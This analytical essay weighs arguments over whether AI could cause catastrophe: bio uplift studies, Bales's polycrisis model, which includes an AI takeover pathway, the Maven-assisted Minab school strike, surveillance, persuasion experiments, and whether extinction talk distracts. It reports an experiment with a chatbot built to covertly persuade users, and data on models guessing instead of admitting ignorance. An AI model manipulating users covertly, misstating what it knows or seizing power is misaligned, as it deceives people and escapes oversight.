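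This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that making a bioweapon requires practical skill and equipment as well as information. It is also a little worrying that anyone in the group without a model succeeded, although completing these tasks is a long way from making a weapon.

However, the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. The results were compatible with anything from a model cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The models also seemed to help with part of the work. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

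*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found much larger effects on work that people can do at a computer. Its participants were also beginners, and language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On some tests, beginners with models matched or beat human experts. The models did not help on one set of long virology questions, for which everyone had received the main scientific paper. The researchers suspect this was because nobody had to search for the information. If so, at least part of the benefit on other tests came from making published material easier to find, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the internet.

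Marcus can cite the computer study as evidence that AI is removing one obstacle to making a pathogen, while Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the laboratory trial as evidence that others remain. The results are compatible because making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as knowledge. But the concern extends beyond beginners, since someone with a biology degree may already have the practical skill and lack only specialized knowledge, which is where the models helped most.

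### What would settle the disagreement

AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks. The most useful test would give both sides equally good models and use networks like those of an ordinary hospital or water company. If the attackers still won nearly every time, that would be strong evidence against the resilience view. Marcus's fears about infrastructure would look exaggerated if defenders with modest budgets usually stopped them.

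Governments could also measure how long the slowest hospitals and utilities take to install an important patch, and how soon attackers start exploiting the flaw. Resilience is working if the gap between the two is shrinking. An average for all organizations would hide the delays, because large technology companies patch quickly and a small town's water supplier may not.

Researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models and roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. They should also include people with some laboratory training. Kapoor and Narayanan want trusted experts to test the other defenses by trying to get past them, for example by checking whether suppliers would sell them dangerous materials. If better models made trained people much more successful and suppliers often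 failed to stop them, it would be very hard to defend the claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

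## Do weapons, surveillance and concentrated power count as catastrophes?

Governments usually work against criminals and terrorists, but there may be nobody strong enough to stop a government or a giant company that does harm with AI. Critics in all four groups worry about this, but few call it catastrophic. LeCun did use the word "catastrophe" for a future in which a few companies control AI, and Gebru borrowed the phrase "existential risk" for company chiefs who avoid oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance and concentrated power as systemic harms.

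### One blow or many

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the word to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". By that definition, no amount of surveillance or inequality could add up to a catastrophe.

The paperclip story illustrates what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view. In it, one superintelligent system causes all the damage. The system can reach everything because everything is connected, and each resource it takes helps it take more.

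Her alternative, the accumulative view, is that many ordinary AI systems damage different parts of society, and each kind of damage makes the others worse. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments spy on their citizens, and convincing fakes are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

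One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without wiping out humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as covid-19 showed. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid reached almost every country within months, and most economies were growing again the next year. She gives a good account of how systemic harms could turn into a catastrophe, but much less reason to think that the catastrophe would be existential.

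### "The current path of capitalism"

Narayanan and Kapoor say the change of focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that her version still relies heavily on malicious actors, such as the hackers who attack the power grid. Their own worry is about capitalism's current path and doesn't depend on such actors.

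They say these harms are unlikely to be existential but give almost no argument for this. Their comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests an argument, because industrialization also provoked the rise of socialism, and workers eventually won better conditions.

Those workers had some power because factory owners needed them, and a strike stopped the factory. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, a strike would achieve very little. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think people will move to new kinds of work even if AI comes to do every task that people do now. Their confidence that capitalism won't end in an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on this forecast about jobs.

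### Several crises at once

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales makes a more detailed case that ordinary harms could combine. He starts from assumptions that Narayanan and Kapoor could mostly accept: no single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI with a goal such as turning the planet into paperclips. Bales also assumes that AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy and the armed forces.

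Bales then argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, and that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He concludes that the total could be an existential catastrophe. He follows Ord in defining this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent dictatorship would count.

In the second and most original step, Bales argues that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. Inequality leaves many ambitious people shut out of the elite, and they may try to overthrow it. Responding to one emergency uses up the staff and money needed for the next, as British hospitals found during covid. Rich people are the most able to act, but they have less reason to than anyone else because they can buy their way out of many problems. If disinformation is widespread, a society may not agree on what is going wrong.

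Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe, two of which involve no AI takeover. In one, a small group uses surveillance and automated armies to gain power that nobody can take back. In another, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to competitors. The AIs pursue easily measured targets such as economic output, and nobody can change course without falling behind. The third is an AI takeover, which he thinks would be easier in a society already in crisis, since AI systems might already hold a great deal of power before attempting one.

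Several of the crises weaken governments, but a permanent dictatorship needs an unusually strong one. Bales suggests that a weak state might fall to a coup, after which its new rulers use AI to strengthen it. That is possible, and weak states have fallen to coups before. He leaves out the ways AI might help, such as better defenses against hackers, because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong. So the paper gives a reason to investigate the danger, but Bales doesn't claim it shows the danger is likely.

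He shows that someone can reject every story about rogue machines and still take existential risk seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain which step of his argument fails.

### Maven and the school in Minab

AI is already used in war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, software powered by Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a month the total had reached 13,000.

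One of the sites they hit on the first day was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. O'Connor gives 156 dead. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 and reported that US military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

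The military had apparently relied on outdated information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that this showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

How much AI contributed is disputed. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper added that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. Bloomberg's sources later described a larger role for Maven, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations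 too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

These accounts can be reconciled. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, and a person can approve a bad recommendation that software has based on bad records. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. CNN's sources said that officials ignored them for "expediency".

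The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by November 26. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held on to it since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how long anyone spent checking the target, or whether the missiles would have hit the school anyway.

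Armies make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. AI most clearly changes the number of targets. If one target in 1,000 were a mistake as bad as Minab, an army that struck 13,000 targets would make 13 such mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment added that people have very little time to review each target, which makes it hard to keep meaningful human control.

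### Is that a catastrophe?

In ordinary speech, the deaths at the school in Minab are certainly a catastrophe. People who study large-scale risks usually mean something bigger. Marcus's threshold, one percent of the population, is about half a million times the death toll at the school. The definition used here, "mass death", has no exact threshold, but it surely includes a war that kills hundreds of thousands of people.

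To call such a war an *AI* catastrophe, though, we would need some reason to think that AI had made it much deadlier. AI might do that by speeding up targeting, or by tempting leaders into wars they would otherwise avoid. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. The risk of unnecessary wars worries me more because of its scale than because of the strength of the evidence, since one such war can kill far more people than one badly chosen target.

 

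The critics who talk most about present harms rarely use the word "catastrophe", probably in part because other people were already using it for their own fears. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, distinguished his fears from Gebru's concerns, which he said were not "existentially serious". After that, a critic who called discrimination or a bombed school a catastrophe might seem to be siding with Hinton.

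Blame may also affect whether critics call a harm a catastrophe. The word covers events nobody is responsible for, such as earthquakes, whereas "war crime" and "negligence" imply that somebody is responsible, which is what Gebru wants people to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor have a simpler reason, since their 2025 essay leaves out military AI, the government use of AI most likely to kill large numbers of people. That makes it easier to place the harms of ordinary government and business below the catastrophic level.

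### Surveillance

Surveillance kills fewer people than war, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends mostly on whether a society can get rid of it. Kasirzadeh cites Poland, where the government used the spyware Pegasus against civil society. Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone. The abuse was serious, but Polish voters were still able to remove that government in 2023, and its successors began investigating how it had used the spyware.

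Pegasus spyware can collect data without AI, but someone has to go through it all, which used to limit how many people a state could watch closely. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to keep watch on a population of 16 million. AI can do much of that work. Bales notes that facial recognition makes video surveillance useful on a previously impossible scale, and that states can use the information to identify protesters. He cites an investigation of the surveillance operation that police in Minnesota built after the murder of George Floyd.

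A government that needs fewer people to watch its citizens also has fewer people who might refuse to cooperate. This is the best argument for treating surveillance as a possible existential risk, because it suggests how a dictatorship might last much longer than earlier ones. Farrell and Shalizi's doubts still apply, since frightened people hide what they think from cameras as well as from informers. The Polish case shows only that a democracy with working elections can recover.

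### A few companies

Control over AI is already concentrated. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make most of the strongest models. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly 60% of the world market for cloud computing, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made about 90% of the most advanced chips. Bales adds that most advanced models come from a few countries, mainly the United States and China.

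The lead in models may be less secure than the lead in computing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been catching up with the best closed ones at hacking within months, but data centers can't be copied that way. Even so, a large market share doesn't guarantee permanent control. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of America's oil, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

That worked because the government was stronger than the company and wasn't too dependent on it to act. A government that needs a company's computers to fight a war has a strong reason to protect that company in court, and the war in Iran gives some reason to worry about such dependence. Five people familiar with the matter said both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal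 Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centers in a federal lawsuit by saying it had used Musk's AI for strikes on Iran.

None of this is a catastrophe yet. It would start to look like one if governments could no longer regulate these companies, or if a government and its suppliers together became too powerful for voters to remove.

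### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Making powerful AI widely available would weaken the largest companies but also help people who want to misuse it. Restricting it would do the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". They oppose nonproliferation partly because it would leave even fewer companies in control.

Kasirzadeh is more hopeful about combining the two approaches. She proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced AI, somewhat as international bodies oversee nuclear technology. Separate regulators would watch for harms building up in particular sectors and share what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this compromise will work, since a central authority is a concentration of power. Bales's argument makes the choice harder, because his list of interacting harms includes both concentrated power and wider access to dangerous weapons.

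The conflict is sharpest over whether to release a model's weights. Governments can also limit a company's power through measures such as competition law, liability and taxes, none of which helps terrorists. A law requiring a warrant for facial recognition restrains the police without affecting who can obtain a model.

Military AI needs different remedies. Giving everyone a copy of Maven wouldn't have protected the children in Minab, and neither would limiting it to a few trusted governments, because the government that used it would have been among those trusted. Lewis wants armies to ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm, which he says they rarely do, and to check the results of their strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They also need enough time to do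 it, so an army that followed this advice would probably have to strike fewer targets per day.

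## Can errors and falsehoods cause a catastrophe?

Analysts, doctors, engineers and voters all need time to question a machine's recommendations because the machine may be wrong. If AI systems don't understand the text they produce, two dangers follow fairly directly. People may come to depend on a system that makes bad mistakes, or false and slanted text may spread until a society can't agree on basic facts. Deflationists accept that AI makes mistakes but disagree about whether these could be disastrous, and about whether AI makes much difference to the second danger.

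### Do unreliable systems fail before anyone depends on them?

Marcus expects a disaster because people are giving power to systems that aren't reliable enough to have it. In 2023 he wrote that current technology "already poses enormous risks that we are ill-prepared for". He also doubts that developers can fix language models. In December 2025 he said the problem is that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

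Narayanan and Kapoor also consider AI unreliable, but they expect this to slow its adoption. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a "capability-reliability gap", where a system can do a task but fails too often for people to rely on it. They call this a major barrier to useful agents, even for jobs like booking travel, where mistakes are costly but not dangerous. On this view, a company selling an error-prone system will lose customers over small mistakes long before anyone lets the system run a power station.

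That works only if customers notice the mistakes in time. Epic's sepsis tool had seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Sepsis is often fatal, so the task was important, and the failure happened in medicine, where Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption most. The damage was limited because the tool only issued warnings and doctors could diagnose sepsis without it.

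Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this "fortunately" wasn't a highly consequential use. But their argument depends on customers and regulators keeping untested systems out of consequential uses, and the sepsis tool shows that they don't always do so.

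### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. On its AA-Omniscience test, it takes the questions a model couldn't answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer rather than admitting that it didn't know. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
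|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so its overall error rate would be lower. If a model knew the answers to 80% of the questions and guessed on 59% of the rest, about 12% of its replies would be wrong. If it guessed on only 4% of the rest, fewer than 1% would be wrong.

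Guessing hasn't driven models out of the market, since the same firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November. Many customers use them for programming, where a wrong guess often shows up when the program runs, so they may not mind much. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction gets no such signal. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model can gain its reputation from work where mistakes are easy to catch and then be used in a hospital, where they are harder to catch.

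The figures are a problem for Marcus too, because Gemini 4 Argon is also a language model, and its low rate suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without abandoning the technology. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

### One fault in many places

A mistake in one hospital isn't a catastrophe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems that run for long enough. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody planned, and a failure in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can step in. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply this theory to AI and warn that AI systems become tightly coupled when they interact directly with one another.

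Services can also fail together without interacting if they all use the same model. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of dangerous prescriptions. If their mistakes are independent, a pharmacy that uses both will miss only 1%. But if both systems use the same model, they may miss the same prescriptions, and the second check would add almost nothing. Comparing hospitals that use the model wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would all be making the same mistake.

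Ordinary software has already failed in many places at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most organizations were working again within days. Recovery was easier because the fault was obvious and staff still knew how to do their jobs without the computers. An AI model that gave bad advice with no obvious sign of failure would be harder to catch, and a hospital that had dismissed its pharmacists couldn't bring them back at short notice.

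Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry more than their confidence in markets suggests. They oppose restricting AI to a few companies partly because doing so would create single points of failure. They disagree with Marcus mostly about whether businesses will keep enough alternatives, including human ones. Competition discourages businesses from keeping them, since spare staff cost money every day and are useful only when something breaks.

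### The deepfakes of 2024

The deflationists disagree more about falsehood. Marcus thinks AI-generated disinformation could start a war, and in Communications of the ACM he wrote of systems that "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". Dennett feared that counterfeit people would destroy democracy. Kapoor and Narayanan think people blame AI for a problem that has other causes.

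In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. After that year's elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in those elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

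They estimated that similar content for each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. In the United States, the News Literacy Project also found seven times as many fakes made with ordinary editing as with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and want more, so making it cheaper changes little.

The best-known fake of that year was a phone message in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. The man who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. They are right about one recording played to everyone, but no campaign could hire enough impersonators to hold a million different conversations, each responding to what the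 voter has just said.

The review is good evidence that AI fakes didn't overwhelm the 2024 elections, though the database may have missed some fakes. It offers little evidence about chatbots that argue with people.

### Persuasion compared with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. For comparison, others chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

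The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Of the people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. This is hard to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on people who already agree, although they were writing about outright false information and these were arguments about policy.

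AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a very good predictor of its effect, better than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were also bad at recognizing false claims. A system can therefore persuade people without understanding a subject or being right about it.

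Another experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity, raised it by less than 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving away a few pence is a very mild test of that prediction, but AI outperformed every group of trained people, which should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident in it.

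When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In those experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that has to wait for an opportunity to persuade, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups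 had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The hidden campaign's effect is uncertain enough that it could be zero.

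The chatbot usually had no chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to help it come up. The chatbot's arguments were short. People who received more of them weren't noticeably more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

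Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers. Velez and colleagues give Narayanan and Kapoor a better argument than the deepfake review does, because they measured what happens when one company controls the chatbot and tries to exploit it.

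A determined company could do more than this, for example by training the model to be persuasive instead of just changing its instructions. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately afterwards, and it may not last. If it fades as fast as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before an election.

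### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can mislead voters without anyone intending to deceive them. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services before the November midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test, and the researchers used the wording of common Google searches. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step.

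*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got similar results on the web. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

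Other researchers got different results. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Princeton audit that found most answers about voting to be 92 to 95% accurate. But *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. The results evidently depend on which chatbots the researchers test and what they count as a mistake.

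The number of voters affected was probably modest. Bode and Groome cite a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about voting and 5.9% had received a misleading answer, about one adult in 200 would have been given wrong or misleading information, and some of those people would have checked it. Errors on this scale could still decide a very close race, especially if they mainly affected one group, such as Spanish speakers, but that would be far less serious than the collapse of democracy.

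### Slow loss of trust

These studies all measure effects on particular people over minutes or months. A general loss of trust would take years and would affect everybody, including the people in the comparison group, so such experiments could miss it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept the danger of the "liar's dividend", in which powerful people dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake. This tactic can work even if no fake has changed anyone's vote.

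AI can spread falsehoods it did not invent, as an episode in October showed. Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey results, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that Wedgewood's numbers had appeared in AI services' answers about 15 midterm races. The New York Times and other organizations that collect polls had also used them. The fraud came out because one of those organizations looked at the raw data and asked questions.

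That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the supply of lies doesn't depend on AI. But they also blame the poor state of public information partly on journalism's falling revenue, and AI may contribute to that fall. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the sources that the AI services cited in Gardner's test. If people read the chatbot's answer and never visit the newspaper, the newspaper may go out of business, leaving fewer people to catch another case like Wedgewood. None of these studies measured this effect. Researchers could look for it by tracking what happens to local papers, whether people believe genuine recordings, and whether they accept election results, though it would be hard to separate AI's effect from that of political polarization.

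Even a severe loss of trust would be a systemic harm rather than a catastrophe, unless it led to something worse, such as people ignoring warnings during a pandemic. The war Marcus fears is different because it might start if just a few officials believed a false report for an hour, without millions of people changing their minds. The small and fading effects in the experiments therefore offer little reassurance about it.

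In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A language model could have given him a fluent explanation for the small number. Armies could test how much this matters by giving officers false AI reports in exercises and recording how many officers check the reports.

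## Does talk of extinction do harm of its own?

Many deflationists think that warnings of human extinction are false alarms and that people are already acting on them. They complain that the warnings distract from present harms, make AI companies richer, rely on baseless probabilities, and give governments a reason to take powers they shouldn't have.

A warning can be true and still do harm, as when a flood warning causes a fatal crush on a bridge. The four complaints, whether right or wrong, therefore don't settle whether AI could kill everyone.

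### Distraction

In September 2026 WIRED published an interview with Gebru whose headline quoted her as saying the doom talk is "meant to distract us". Bender and colleagues put the interview on their reading list for people frightened by that month's warnings. Gebru's claim is about motives, which are hard to check, but the warnings could distract people even if nobody intends them to.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people of different political views were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But her examples don't fit the distraction theory well, because company chiefs and researchers had been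 warning about extinction since at least 2023, and opposition to data centers grew anyway.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the theory on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. A control group read nothing. Each of the other groups read five headlines with short introductions on a single subject, which was either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group.

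Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower.

| Effect of reading about existential risk on ratings | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
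| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and corrected for the likelihood that some would appear to succeed by luck. After the correction, only three of these changes were statistically significant: the two increases for existential harm and February's increase for immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 in May was just short of significance. It is the only result that fits the distraction theory, and the larger June experiment, which they designed partly as a replication, didn't reproduce it. Participants in June also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

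Hoes doesn't seem to have set out to defend the warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticizes her for calling the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

That caution is sensible, because a rating scale doesn't make people choose between dangers. They can give every danger a nine, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, and cites no other experiments on that point. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding and regulators' attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues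 that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

There is some evidence that talk of extinction distracts researchers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do, and that remarkably little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. But researchers may neglect this question for other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding out what a criminal did with a model, which is much harder than testing one.

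Experts worry about a wide range of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the top choice was only about twice as common as it would have been by chance. These experts had evidently not forgotten nearer dangers, though the five-year horizon probably favored such answers.

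Some people make sacrifices to act on a present danger even though they consider extinction the greater one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and still ranks extinction first. His example doesn't show how common this is.

In a better experiment, people would divide a fixed budget among AI's dangers after weeks of news coverage instead of five headlines. Researchers could also check whether grants and legislative hearings on discrimination or labor fell as those on extinction rose. Until someone does these studies, Gebru's claim looks weak as it applies to the public and remains unproven for institutions.

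### Who profits from the fear

Companies don't usually boast that their products might kill everyone. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer. The critics therefore need to explain why AI companies would behave so differently.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that extinction warnings help sell AI because they imply that people building something powerful enough to destroy humanity are doing the most important work in the world and deserve unprecedented investment. Gebru told Duran that the coded message is that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control AI and that anyone else will bring an apocalypse, which would also give people a reason to choose a particular company. This message would appeal especially to armies, since they want dangerous weapons and fear that an enemy might get them first.

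Gebru links talk of extinction to defense contracts and to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. But she also says the companies are now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her theory is hard to test because it would explain both outcomes, and Anthropic's shares did start trading in November.

Marcus, by contrast, thinks that at least some people at these companies sincerely believe the warnings, but that the warnings have made the companies richer anyway. He says venture capitalists invest billions more each time the doomers warn that AI will kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety work the doomers have paid for has been shown to solve the main problem.

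He is probably right that the executives are sincere. Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic employee whose warning spread widely in September, said that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. A company using fear as advertising would do the opposite. Coxon is only one witness, though, and talk of extinction can help a company's business even if its executives believe what they say.

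The claim that these warnings attract investment is harder to judge. Investors may have put billions into AI because they heard that it was dangerous, or because the products were improving and customers were paying for them. Both happened at the same time, so the total invested doesn't show which was the reason. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell in September during the latest warnings, when effective advertising should have raised them. But a few days of trading are weak evidence about a decade of investment.

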